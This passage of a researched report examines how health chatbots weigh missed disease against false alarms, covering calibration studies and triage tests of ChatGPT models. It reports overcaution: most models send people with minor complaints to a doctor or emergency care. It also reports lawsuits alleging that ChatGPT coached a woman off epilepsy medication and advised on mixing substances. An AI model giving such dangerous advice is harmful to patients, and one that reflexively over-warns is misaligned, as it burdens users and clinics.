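Two other suits concern drugs more than symptoms. In October 2026 a family sued OpenAI over the death of a woman ChatGPT had allegedly coached to stop taking her epilepsy medication (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). Her parents allege that the chatbot told her to keep coming off it even when she had seizures (Guetta, 2026, *אל תספרי לרופא*, "Don't Tell the Doctor"). OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI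 Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit filed in May by the family of a student who died or was harmed by an overdose, allegedly after following the chatbot's advice on mixing substances.

Legislators may add to the pressure. Tanatarova (2026) reports in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* that a draft bill in Utah would establish who is legally responsible when medical AI harms a patient, which could include AI developers.

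Liability gives a company a reason to have its chatbot warn people, but the company's threshold for warning may be much lower than its users'. Suppose B is 99 times H for the user, and the company pays for 1% of the harm from missed cases but only 0.01% of the harm from false alarms. A missed case then costs the company 9,900 times as much as a false alarm, so its threshold is about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. The company pays for a smaller share of the harm from false alarms because someone sent to hospital unnecessarily rarely has losses worth suing over, which is also why a count of lawsuits can't show whether false reassurance is more common than false alarm.

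### A test of whether models weigh the two errors

The argument for warnings assumes that a chatbot's caution reflects how harmful a missed disease would be compared with a false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested this on four models with publicly available weights, two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. They gave the models the records of 768 women, including age, blood glucose and body mass index, and asked for a one-word answer on whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low.

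When the prompt didn't mention costs, all four models answered "high" for most women, including 88% to 98% of those who developed diabetes and 51% to 72% of those who did not. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, had a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 53%. If 10% of women in a population developed diabetes (an invented figure), only about 16% of those the model labelled high-risk would do so.

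This lean could come from sensible caution about missing cases or from neglect of how many women stay well. To test how the models weighed the two errors, Liu and colleagues stated in the prompt how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using 11 ratios from 20 to 1 in one direction to 20 to 1 in the other. A model that used these ratios correctly would answer "high" more readily as missed cases became worse, and "low" more readily as false alarms did.

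The researchers told each of the four models how bad each error was, using three different wordings, which made 12 tests. Only the two larger models responded correctly in both directions, and only with the original wording. Both failed when the researchers paraphrased it. In most of the failures, the models mainly reacted to the size of the number, whichever error it described. Telling the models that the two errors were equally bad was enough to move all four towards "low".

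The models had both pieces of information they needed but didn't combine them reliably. Liu and colleagues could tell from the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt) which error was worse according to the prompt. They could also rank the women by risk about as well as conventional statistical programs do.

The models tested were small or fairly old, and one-word answers left them no room to reason. Liu and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work. They also used a single, well-known public dataset, and a "high risk" label is not advice about what to do. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best current chatbots. But they show that a model can lean towards warnings without responding properly to costs, which makes it hard to defend a model's cautious answers by assuming that it has weighed those costs.

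### Web searches that led to rare disease

False alarms also do harm, and people worried about them well before chatbots. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2009), two Microsoft researchers, studied how web searches about common symptoms turn into searches about serious disease. They first counted how often pages about a symptom mentioned each of three possible causes. They did this for 40 million web pages, the top ten results of a general search engine, and the top ten results of a medical site.

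| Symptom and serious cause (White and Horvitz) | Share of mentions, 40 million pages | Share, top ten search results | Share, medical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches, ALS (a fatal nerve disease) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain, heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

White and Horvitz put the yearly incidence of brain tumours at about 1 in 10,000 and that of ALS at about 1 in 55,000. A worried reader could easily mistake the percentages in the table for probabilities of disease. The percentages also cover only the three causes that the researchers chose, leaving out others such as migraine.

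The first column shows roughly how much ordinary web text exaggerates tumours. If at most 5 in 10,000 people with a recent headache have one, a 3% share of mentions means that web pages connect headaches with tumours at least 60 times too often. That is a large distortion, though far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the earlier invented example. The search engine exaggerated the connection much further. White and Horvitz suggest that this happens because worried people click on frightening results, and a ranking system that learns from clicks moves those results up. Training a chatbot on preferred answers could have the same effect.

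Next, they examined the search records of 8,732 people who had looked up at least one of 12 common symptoms and had agreed to share their data. In 5.3% of the 11,158 sessions involving a symptom, the searches moved on to a serious disease or a more severe form of the complaint. In 7.4%, the searches moved on to a harmless explanation, and the other 87.3% showed no change.

Those often-quoted figures are too low. White and Horvitz read 250 of the "no change" sessions and found many cases that their program had missed. After correcting for this, they estimated that about a third of all sessions involved a serious disease and about a quarter a harmless cause. But in nearly half of the missed serious cases, the person had typed the name of the disease before the symptom or together with it, so search results can't have caused the initial worry. White and Horvitz also acknowledge that search records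 can't prove anxiety, since some people may just have been curious.

In a survey of 515 Microsoft employees, only 3.5% considered themselves hypochondriacs, but 39.4% had at some point worried about a serious condition that they turned out not to have. More than three quarters had at least once taken the order of search results as a sign of how likely each disease was. It is therefore risky for a chatbot to list causes from most to least dangerous without explaining the order.

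In the survey, 23.7% of respondents said that something they read online had led them to book a medical appointment they would not otherwise have made. Of these 122 people, 73% said the appointment showed their worries were unjustified. White and Horvitz present this as a harm of searching. But if the other 27% had something that needed treatment, the appointments were worthwhile by the action threshold as long as treating a sick person did at least 2.7 times as much good as a wasted visit did harm. Most doctors would gladly accept that ratio. The share who needed treatment is probably lower than 27%, because someone can leave an appointment worried without being ill. Only about one in ten of the employees invited to take the survey completed it, and they answered from memory.

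### Anxiety and care after chatbot advice

Many people now ask chatbots these questions. Tanatarova reports that in a March 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 32% of adults said they had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. In another KFF survey, 29% said they used chatbots for health information at least monthly. The two figures come from different questions, so they can't be combined to work out what share of users ask every month. According to the Winters complaint, OpenAI puts the number at hundreds of millions of people a day, far more than the 40 million that Weinstock quotes.

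It is less clear what people do with the answers. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited through an online research platform, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 (48%) followed the advice, and 12 (19%) checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites, so these users seem to have been less inclined to act on a chatbot's answer or to verify it.

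This is weak evidence about false alarms. With only 63 users, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 36% to 61% rather than 48%, even if those users were typical of chatbot users. The survey questioned people only once and relied on their own reports. It also doesn't show whether those who followed the advice saw a doctor or stayed home, or whether they needed care.

Anecdotes suggest that chatbots' warnings do distress some people. A dentist told Tanatarova that some patients arrive worried about needing a lot of work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth. The chatbot may have mistaken a stain for a cavity. But a dentist doesn't meet the people who never booked an appointment because a chatbot reassured them, rightly or wrongly.

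Anxious people may ask chatbots more questions, so comparing the anxiety of users and non-users would not show whether chatbots' answers cause anxiety. A stronger study would randomly assign people with a new symptom to different answers, such as one that lists serious causes and one that also gives the probability of each. It would measure their anxiety before and after they read the answer, then record their medical visits, tests and diagnoses for several months. It would need a very large number of people to detect any difference in missed disease, but far fewer to detect a difference in anxiety.

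### How false alarms add up

With so many users, even a little too much caution can cause many unnecessary doctor visits. Suppose that a tenth of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day have a new symptom, and that needless warnings send an extra 1% of them to a doctor. That would be 40,000 unnecessary visits a day, or almost 15 million a year. Both fractions are invented, and a large number of users also multiplies missed cases. If every additional user adds the same benefit and the same harm, the number of users doesn't change how likely a disease must be to justify a warning.

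The threshold for advising someone to see a doctor rises when clinics are full. In a British survey, 49.5% of people had a headache within two weeks, which would be 4,950 people in a practice with 10,000 patients. If a chatbot persuaded one in ten of them to come in, the practice would need 495 appointments, and on average it would find at most one tumour for every 2,000 such visits. Each appointment would delay another patient, so sending in someone with a headache would help only if they were more likely to benefit than the patient who had to wait, which is doubtful for an ordinary headache.

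A visit can also lead to other harms. Healthy people who have many blood tests often get at least one abnormal result, which may need investigation. Doctors often overestimate the chance of disease themselves, so they don't always correct a false alarm and may prescribe treatment the person doesn't need. H includes all of these harms, so counting only the half-day in the waiting room makes the threshold too low.

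Repeated false alarms may also reduce B if people learn to ignore them. A chatbot that adds the same brain tumour warning to every answer about headaches gives users no information about whether they have a tumour, because people with and without one see the warning equally often (a likelihood ratio of 1). A warning that applies only if the person is also confused is far more useful, because confusion together with a headache makes a tumour much more likely.

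## Whether a model's stated probabilities can be trusted

The action threshold is useful only to people who have a sound estimate of their own risk to compare with it. People disagree about whether a chatbot can supply that estimate, because some think models ignore base rates and others think models have learned them well. Rodman and colleagues' four patients can't settle this, because four estimates are too few to show how closely a model's probabilities match actual frequencies.

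### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of all the people it gives a 10% chance of having a disease, about one in ten should have it.

Suppose ten people have a cough, and a model estimates a 20% chance of influenza for five of them and an 80% chance for the other five. One person in the 20% group and four in the 80% group turn out to have influenza, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

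The Brier score measures how far the estimates are from the outcomes. For each person, we take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for well) and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. An ill person with an estimate of 20% adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a well person with the same estimate adds 0.2² = 0.04. The 80% group is the mirror image, which makes the score

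(1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

A model that gave estimates of 0% and 100% for the same two groups would score 0.20, because two of its ten estimates would be completely wrong. A model that gave 50% for everyone would score 0.25. It would be perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten people have influenza, but its estimates would not help distinguish the ill people from the well ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually as the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen well person, which would be 50% if the estimates were random guesses.

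The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true estimate gives the best expected score. If the real chance is p and the model says q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the model says, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p.

Another common measure is the expected calibration error. Estimates are sorted into groups of similar probability, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean estimate and the share of people in that group who were ill, with more weight given to groups containing more estimates.

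Large errors about rare diseases barely change either measure. In the British records, about 2 in 1,000 patients with a recorded headache had a brain tumour. A model that gave all of them a 0.2% chance would have a Brier score of 0.0020. A model that gave all of them a 5% chance would score 0.0043 and have a calibration error of under 5 percentage points. Those results would look good in a published table, although the estimate is 25 times too high. For rare diseases, it is better to compare predicted and actual totals. The second model predicts 50 tumours per 1,000 patients, when the actual number is about 2.

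### Three ways to get a probability

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it for a number, reading the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, or asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) applies all three methods to one example, in which a person writes that they have stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers appendicitis.

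| Method | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|
| Average probability of the parts of the word | 76% |
| Share of 15 repeated answers | 67% |
| Number the model gave after writing an analysis | 60% |

Language models write words in fragments. The 76% figure for "appendicitis" is the average of the probabilities the model gave to three fragments: 32% for "append", 97% for "icit" and almost 100% for "is". The probability of writing the whole word is their product, about 31%. The average is much higher because it includes the last two fragments, whose probabilities mostly reflect how the word is spelled rather than how likely the diagnosis is.

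The 67% also depends on the sampling temperature. The researchers sampled the 15 answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds between competing words. That alone could raise an option from 32% to 67% if each of the other options were unlikely. The patient is invented, so none of these figures can be checked against a true answer.

Each method has practical drawbacks as well. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that word probabilities become less reliable after a model has been trained on human preferences, and that repeated sampling requires running the model several times for each question. Some researchers combine methods by asking for a number and reading the probabilities of its digits. In the version described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model completes a number that starts with "0.", and the estimate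 is

sum over digits d from 0 to 9 of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

The lowest value this formula can produce is 5%. That does little harm when the question is whether an exam answer is right, but it makes the method useless for estimating a risk of 1 in 1,000.

### Next-word probability and the chance of disease

Training on text teaches a model how likely words are to come next, and those probabilities need not match the share of patients who have a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, tested how much the two differ, and published the full study as *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025).

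The researchers used the records of 660 hospital patients whose condition was getting worse. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers gave two older open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values. To get word probabilities, they asked whether the patient had a given disease, offered the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No", and compared the probabilities of the two letters. Separately, they asked the models how likely the disease was.

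Both methods distinguished patients who were ill from those who were not at about chance level, with discrimination averaging 49.9% for the letters and 50.9% for the stated percentages. The risk estimates from the letters were nearly the same for every patient, between 32.3% and 33.7%.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the estimates got worse for less common diseases. For the letters, this could simply be because the rates of those diseases were further from one third. An estimate stuck at 33% would miss the true rate of sepsis by 10 points, abnormal rhythms by 17 and heart failure by 22. The reported calibration errors are close to these, at about 7, 18 to 21, and 21 to 25 points, so they mostly reflect each disease's distance from one third.

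The stated percentages were worse and also unstable. Llama's calibration error for heart failure was 77 points. Since only 11% of patients were ill, its average estimate must have been at least 66%. When the patient's sex was added to the description, the error fell to 1 point, although knowing a patient's sex can't change the risk of heart failure by nearly that much.

A conventional statistical program trained on the same records did better than the language models at every task. It did nearly as well on sepsis when the researchers replaced the records with the numbers the models computed internally while reading them. The models had therefore retained useful information that their answers didn't reflect. But the statistical program had an advantage because it was trained on patients with known diagnoses, so it also learned how common each disease was in this hospital.

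Word probabilities can also err in the opposite direction, by being too extreme. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, the models' raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Adjusting them to fit real outcomes brought their Brier scores level with those of conventional programs.

### Newer models

Calibration has improved since then, at least on exams. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical questions and asked how certain they were of each answer. GPT-5 got 91.1% right with a calibration error of 6.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 88.6% right with an error of 6.0. The older GPT-4o had an error of 12.7. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but overconfident, with an error of 9.4.

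These numbers measure how well a model's confidence reflects whether its exam answers are right, not how well it estimates a person's risk. A model may be right to give 95% confidence to "brain tumour" as the answer to an exam question that describes a textbook case, but that doesn't show how it would answer someone with an ordinary headache. The models were also worst calibrated, and consistently overconfident, in social and preventive medicine, the subject that includes epidemiology.

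The measures can also give conflicting results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 had a calibration error of 25 points and Gemini Pro 3 had one of 8. Yet their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.109, because the Brier score also improves when a model gives higher probabilities to correct answers.

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in a study of real risk, *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. They asked GPT-5.5 Thinking how likely patients with a brain haemorrhage were to develop a dangerous shortage of blood to the brain, which happened to 60 of the 201 patients in the main analysis. The model's discrimination was between 70% and 75%, about the same as that of two intensive care specialists.

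The model's Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189, depending on how many days of data it had. Giving every patient the base rate of 30% would score 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the model's estimates were 10% to 13% better, a modest gain on a difficult task. The model's ratings of its confidence in each estimate were less useful, since about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

A current model can thus give usable risk estimates for a group of very ill people in which the complication is common. None of these studies tested whether it can do so when the true risk is 1 in 1,000.

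### Whether decisions follow the stated numbers

A model's stated probability may have little connection to what it recommends. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (first released as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*). They asked models for the probability of a condition in one conversation and for a diagnosis of the same patient in another.

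Their main test takes all the patients to whom a model gave the same chance of disease, for example 40%, and compares how often it diagnoses the disease in those who have it and those who don't. If the stated probability reflects everything the model uses to judge whether they are ill, the two rates should be equal. If the model diagnoses the ill patients more often, its decisions draw on information that the stated probability leaves out.

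All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, most of them by a small margin. Knowing who was actually ill improved predictions of the model's decisions by less than 5% in nine combinations and by 23% in the worst. When GPT-5 reasoned at length, its decisions matched its stated probabilities more closely on all four tasks, and it never became significantly less likely to diagnose a disease as the probability it gave for that disease rose.

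Random variation probably explains part of the mismatch. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points, so a single answer can differ from the model's average estimate. Yamin and colleagues also found that models' estimates for different groups are often inconsistent with their estimates for everyone combined. If a model gives 4% for patients under 50 and 30% for older ones, and estimates that half of the patients are older, its estimate for all patients should be 17%. The models' overall estimates usually differed from such averages by much more than a simple statistical program's did.

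One of the prompts included an instruction to "consider the prior probability of the condition in the general population" and then update it. This changed GPT-5's estimates by about 14 points with long reasoning, DeepSeek R1's by 20 and Llama-4 Scout's by 27, more than they varied between repeats. The study doesn't report whether the new estimates were more accurate. Li and Rui's similar instruction made GPT-4o overstate the base rate, so a large change doesn't necessarily mean the estimates improved.

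A model that starts from the general population's base rate will also underestimate the risk for many of these patients, unless it then counts their being in hospital as evidence.

In another prompt, the stated penalty was the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome. Unlike the Brier score, this rule rewards exaggeration. If the true chance is 30%, the expected penalty for an estimate of q is 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × q = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. To minimize its expected penalty, a model should therefore have answered 0% for every risk below 50%. GPT-5 with long reasoning barely changed its answers. This helps anyone who wants a plain estimate, but it is another case of a model not adjusting to the stated consequences of errors, as with the diabetes prompts of Liu and colleagues.

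### How an earlier estimate affects a later one

People often return to the same conversation with new symptoms, so a chatbot may see its own earlier estimate when it makes a new one. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang measured how much an earlier estimate affects a new one. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of intensive care patients and asked for the chance that each would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt also stated a previous estimate of that risk, which they set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% while leaving everything else unchanged.

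When the earlier estimate was 90% instead of 10%, the new estimate was 26.2 percentage points higher on average. In a second experiment, on the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the difference was 24.5 points.

Whether that is too much depends on what the earlier number means. If it were a base rate, going from 10% to 90% should multiply the odds by

(90/10) / (10/90) = 81

A rise of 26 points centred on 50%, from 37% to 63%, multiplies the odds by only about 2.9. By that standard, the model gave the number far too little weight. But the number was supposed to be the model's own earlier estimate for the same patient, and most of the information behind such an estimate was still in the record. Adjusting for the number would count that information twice, so the right change was close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a number a model should mostly ignore can shift its estimate,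 but not how the model would use a real prevalence.

A model's reliance on its earlier estimates could matter for both alarming and reassuring answers. The Winters complaint alleges that GPT-4o kept attributing new symptoms to an old diagnosis. In Zeng and Zhang's records, showing the model its real previous estimate made the new one less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. It also raised the estimated risk by 9.5 points on average. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong reduced that estimate's influence by only 1.3 points and made the errors slightly larger.

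The model also changed its estimate more in response to signs of worsening breathing than to signs of improvement. Strong signs of worsening raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. For strong and moderate changes, the imbalance remained after the researchers allowed for how far each estimate could still rise or fall. Some imbalance could be correct, though, because a drop in oxygen may be stronger evidence that someone needs a ventilator than an equal rise is evidence that they don't.

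Qwen3-8B was already poor at the task, with discrimination of 54.5% and a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Seven other open models also became less accurate, by at least 0.4 points, when shown their earlier estimates, but none was close to the best models of late 2026.

### What models mean by "rare"

Chatbots often describe risks in words rather than numbers, and the words can mislead even when the underlying estimate is good. For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) posed as patients and asked four chatbots from early 2025 what ten such words meant. The table compares the chatbots' answers with the European Commission's definitions for side effects on drug labels and with what people in surveys say the words mean.

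| Word | European drug labels | Average of four models | Average of lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 64.8% | 60.1% |

On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects at most 1 person in 1,000. The models' estimate for "rare" was 42 times that. Someone who reads the word on a leaflet and asks a chatbot to explain it could greatly overestimate the risk. The models also differed from one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated "common" at 16.5%, while Gemini 2.0 estimated it at 65.5%.

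For "rare", "uncommon" and "common", the models' figures in the table were too high but closer to the official definitions than people's own were, so a person who thinks "rare" means 10% would get a slightly better answer from the chatbot. This suggests a milder problem than the claim in a news summary from Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, that AI amplifies people's misunderstandings of these words. The experiment tested how models interpret the words, not how they choose them. A model might define "rare" as 4% and still write that a brain tumour is a rare cause of headache when it estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000. A reader who takes "rare" to mean 10% will then overestimate the risk a hundredfold, and the model's interpretation of the word won't have caused the error.

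The simplest remedy is to give a number, which most patients prefer, but the chatbots often didn't. Without special instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave no number in about 93% of their answers, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude in 31%. Anxious people are the most likely to imagine the worst, and a number could correct them, but anxious wording made the odds of getting no number 4.6 times as high. Claude left out the number in 43% of its answers to anxious questions. A severe condition made the odds of getting no number 3.3 times as high.

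Newer models also change their wording in response to worry. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro about a brain aneurysm on behalf of patients who feared either a rupture or the treatment. Gemini opened with its recommendation in 30% of answers to patients afraid of treatment and 4.5% of answers to those afraid of a rupture. Both groups were anxious, so the comparison can't show whether current models still give calm people more numbers.

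### How the test set changes the result

A model can be well calibrated on one group of people and badly miscalibrated on another. Suppose a model detects a disease with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test of 1,000 people, half of whom have the disease, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 who are ill and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 who are not. Its positive predictive value is 400 / 450, or 89%, so it is well calibrated on this group if it gives a probability of 89% each time it flags someone.

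If 2% of 1,000 people have the disease, which is still high for most serious diseases, the model flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not. Only 14% of the people it flags are ill, but its stated probability of illness is still 89%.

If we know both base rates, we can correct the estimate:

new odds = stated odds × (odds of disease in the new group / odds of disease in the test group)

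An estimate of 89% corresponds to odds of 8 to 1. The odds of disease were 1 to 1 in the test and are 2 to 98 in the new group, so the corrected odds are 8 × (2/98) ≈ 0.16, or a probability of 14%.

When a test set has equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a model that has learned the real base rate looks badly calibrated, and one that overstates risk can look good. In their ventilator study, Zeng and Zhang matched 1,000 patients who needed a ventilator with 1,000 who didn't, although only about 7.5% of the eligible patients in the hospital's records needed one. If half of the test cases were positive, a model that gave every patient the hospital's true rate of 7.5% would get a Brier score of 0.43, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

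The correction assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same, which fails if the people without the disease differ between the study and the setting where the model is used. In Gao and colleagues' study, the patients without sepsis were still deteriorating in hospital, and in Ay and colleagues' study, all the patients had had a brain haemorrhage. Such studies can show how well a model separates one serious illness from another, but not how often it would give a high risk to someone who is tired after a bad week.

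No formula can recover that missing number. In the example with 2% prevalence, the 90% specificity came from the test. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy people who ask about a symptom, 62% of the people it flagged would be ill, compared with 7.5% if it wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy people. A test set without healthy people can't distinguish between these two cases.

Labeling errors also distort evaluations more when a disease is rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated evaluations in which a language model labels people as ill or healthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill, and the model labels all of them correctly but also labels 90 of the 900 healthy people as ill. A perfect diagnostic system would find the 100 real cases but appear to miss the other 90, so its measured sensitivity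 would be 53%. At 2% prevalence, with the same share of healthy people mislabeled, it would be 17%. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the system misses most cases and adjust it to diagnose illness more readily.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive test would include everyone who reported a symptom, to preserve the real base rates. Researchers could start with unpublished general practice records, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. They would take every patient who reported a new headache, tiredness or cough, and add survey participants who had the same symptoms but didn't see a doctor. They would turn each record into a plain-language message and ask the model for the probability of several diseases and of no disease. The following year's records would supply the outcomes.

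Testing a model's stated probabilities takes a manageable number of patients. Of 20,000 patients who see a GP about a headache, about 40 should have a brain tumour. A model that gives each of the 20,000 patients a 5% chance predicts 1,000 tumours, and even a twofold error would be detectable in a sample this size.

To find the source of any error, the researchers would also need to change the base rate while the symptoms stay the same, as in the influenza test proposed earlier. They could then fit the model's answers to a version of the earlier formula with one more term:

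stated odds = k × (odds before)ᵃ × (likelihood ratio)ᵇ

Correct reasoning now also requires k to equal 1. As before, a is below 1 if models neglect base rates and above 1 if they give them too much weight. With a = 0.5, the estimated odds are 100 times too high for a disease with odds of 1 to 10,000 and 10 times too high for one with odds of 1 to 100. With a = 1.2, they are about six times too low for the rarer disease and about two and a half times too low for the other.

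The third possibility is that a is close to 1 but k is well above 1. The model would then respond correctly to differences in prevalence but overstate the probability of every disease by the same factor, as it would if it left out the people who aren't ill.

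## Whether chatbots send people with harmless symptoms to a doctor

Many people who ask a chatbot about a symptom want to know what to do, not how likely each disease is. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, cites a KFF survey in which 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Triage is deciding how urgently someone needs care. Over-triage is advising more urgent care than a case needs, and under-triage is advising care that isn't urgent enough.

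A model that overstates the chance of rare diseases will probably send many people with minor complaints to a doctor. Most tests find that chatbots do send many such people to a doctor, at least when given only the symptoms. The reason is harder to establish, because a model that estimates the risks correctly but gives cautious advice will do the same.

### Minor complaints and 22 ChatGPT models

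*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 45 real cases from people who had described their symptoms in an online community and asked whether and where to seek care. Two physicians judged that 2 cases were emergencies, 30 needed a doctor less urgently and 13 needed only self-care. The cases included a ligament strained the day before and a single day of mild diarrhoea, according to *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, a HealthCapital statement about the study.

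Each model classified every case ten times, for a total of 9,900 answers. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, an earlier version of the paper that tested only 16 models, reported 78% for o1-mini.

Neither figure is impressive, because a program that recognised the two emergencies and sent everyone else to a doctor would get 32 of the 45 cases right, or 71%. Most of the models behaved much like that program. Across all 22, only about 10% of the answers to the self-care cases were right, and nine models never recommended self-care in any of those cases.

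| Model (Kopka and colleagues) | Self-care cases correctly advised self-care | Other cases advised to seek care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 97% |
| o1-mini | 15% | 99% |
| o4-mini-high | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 1% | 100% |

The model o4-mini-high did best on the self-care cases, but it also recommended self-care to 14% of the people who needed a doctor. Its self-care recommendations were right 59% of the time. GPT-5 recommended self-care less often but was right about 85% of the time when it did.

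o4-mini-high didn't clearly give better advice than GPT-5.2, which sent almost everyone to a doctor. For every 45 people, o4-mini-high would prevent about six needless visits but cause about four people to miss a visit they needed. Its advice is better only if missing a needed visit is less than about 1.4 times as bad as making a needless one, and most people would probably say it is worse than that.

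GPT-5.2's choices between a doctor and an emergency department are harder to defend. Of its 217 errors, 216 were too urgent. At most 129 of those can have come from self-care cases, so in the other 87 it told people who needed an ordinary appointment to seek emergency care. It made this error in 29% of its answers for such cases.

Kopka and colleagues suggest that models which reason before answering recognise minor complaints better because the judgment takes common sense. Some reasoning models scored low, however, which counts against this as a full explanation. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the newest model in the study, was tested in January 2026 and correctly recommended self-care in one of 130 attempts. OpenAI has released several models since then.

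The physicians' labels are also only an approximation. They read short descriptions, and nobody examined these people or checked what happened to them later.

### Taking the least urgent of ten answers

The models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. GPT-5 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 42% of the cases, according to HealthCapital. Kopka and colleagues tried to use this variation by taking the least urgent of each model's ten answers. Accuracy on the self-care cases rose by 14 percentage points on average, and o4-mini-high's rose from 48% to 77%. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points. Taking the most common answer instead made almost no difference.

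The method works because one reassuring answer in ten is enough. Suppose a model recommends self-care for a minor complaint in 20% of its answers, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Taking the least urgent of ten answers also makes the model more likely to under-triage emergencies. If it under-triages an emergency in 10% of its answers, the least urgent of ten will under-triage it with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

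Taking the least urgent of GPT-5's answers to each case would make it miss one of the study's two emergencies. GPT-5 recognised the emergencies in 17 of 20 attempts with reasoning and 18 of 20 without. All its mistakes were on the same case, since every model got the other one right every time.

Kopka and colleagues warn that the method could miss emergencies "with fatal consequences", and say that only developers should use it, after further safety testing. Two emergencies are far too few to measure the danger, because a model that gets both right could still have a true success rate as low as 16% (the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval). People unknowingly use the same method when they keep asking a chatbot about their chest pain until it tells them not to worry.

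### ChatGPT Health erred in both directions

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service within days of its launch in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading comment about the symptoms, such as a friend's reassurance. This produced 960 responses. For half of the 60 versions, three physicians had settled on a single correct level of urgency.

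| Correct advice (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | Vignettes | Responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 48% |

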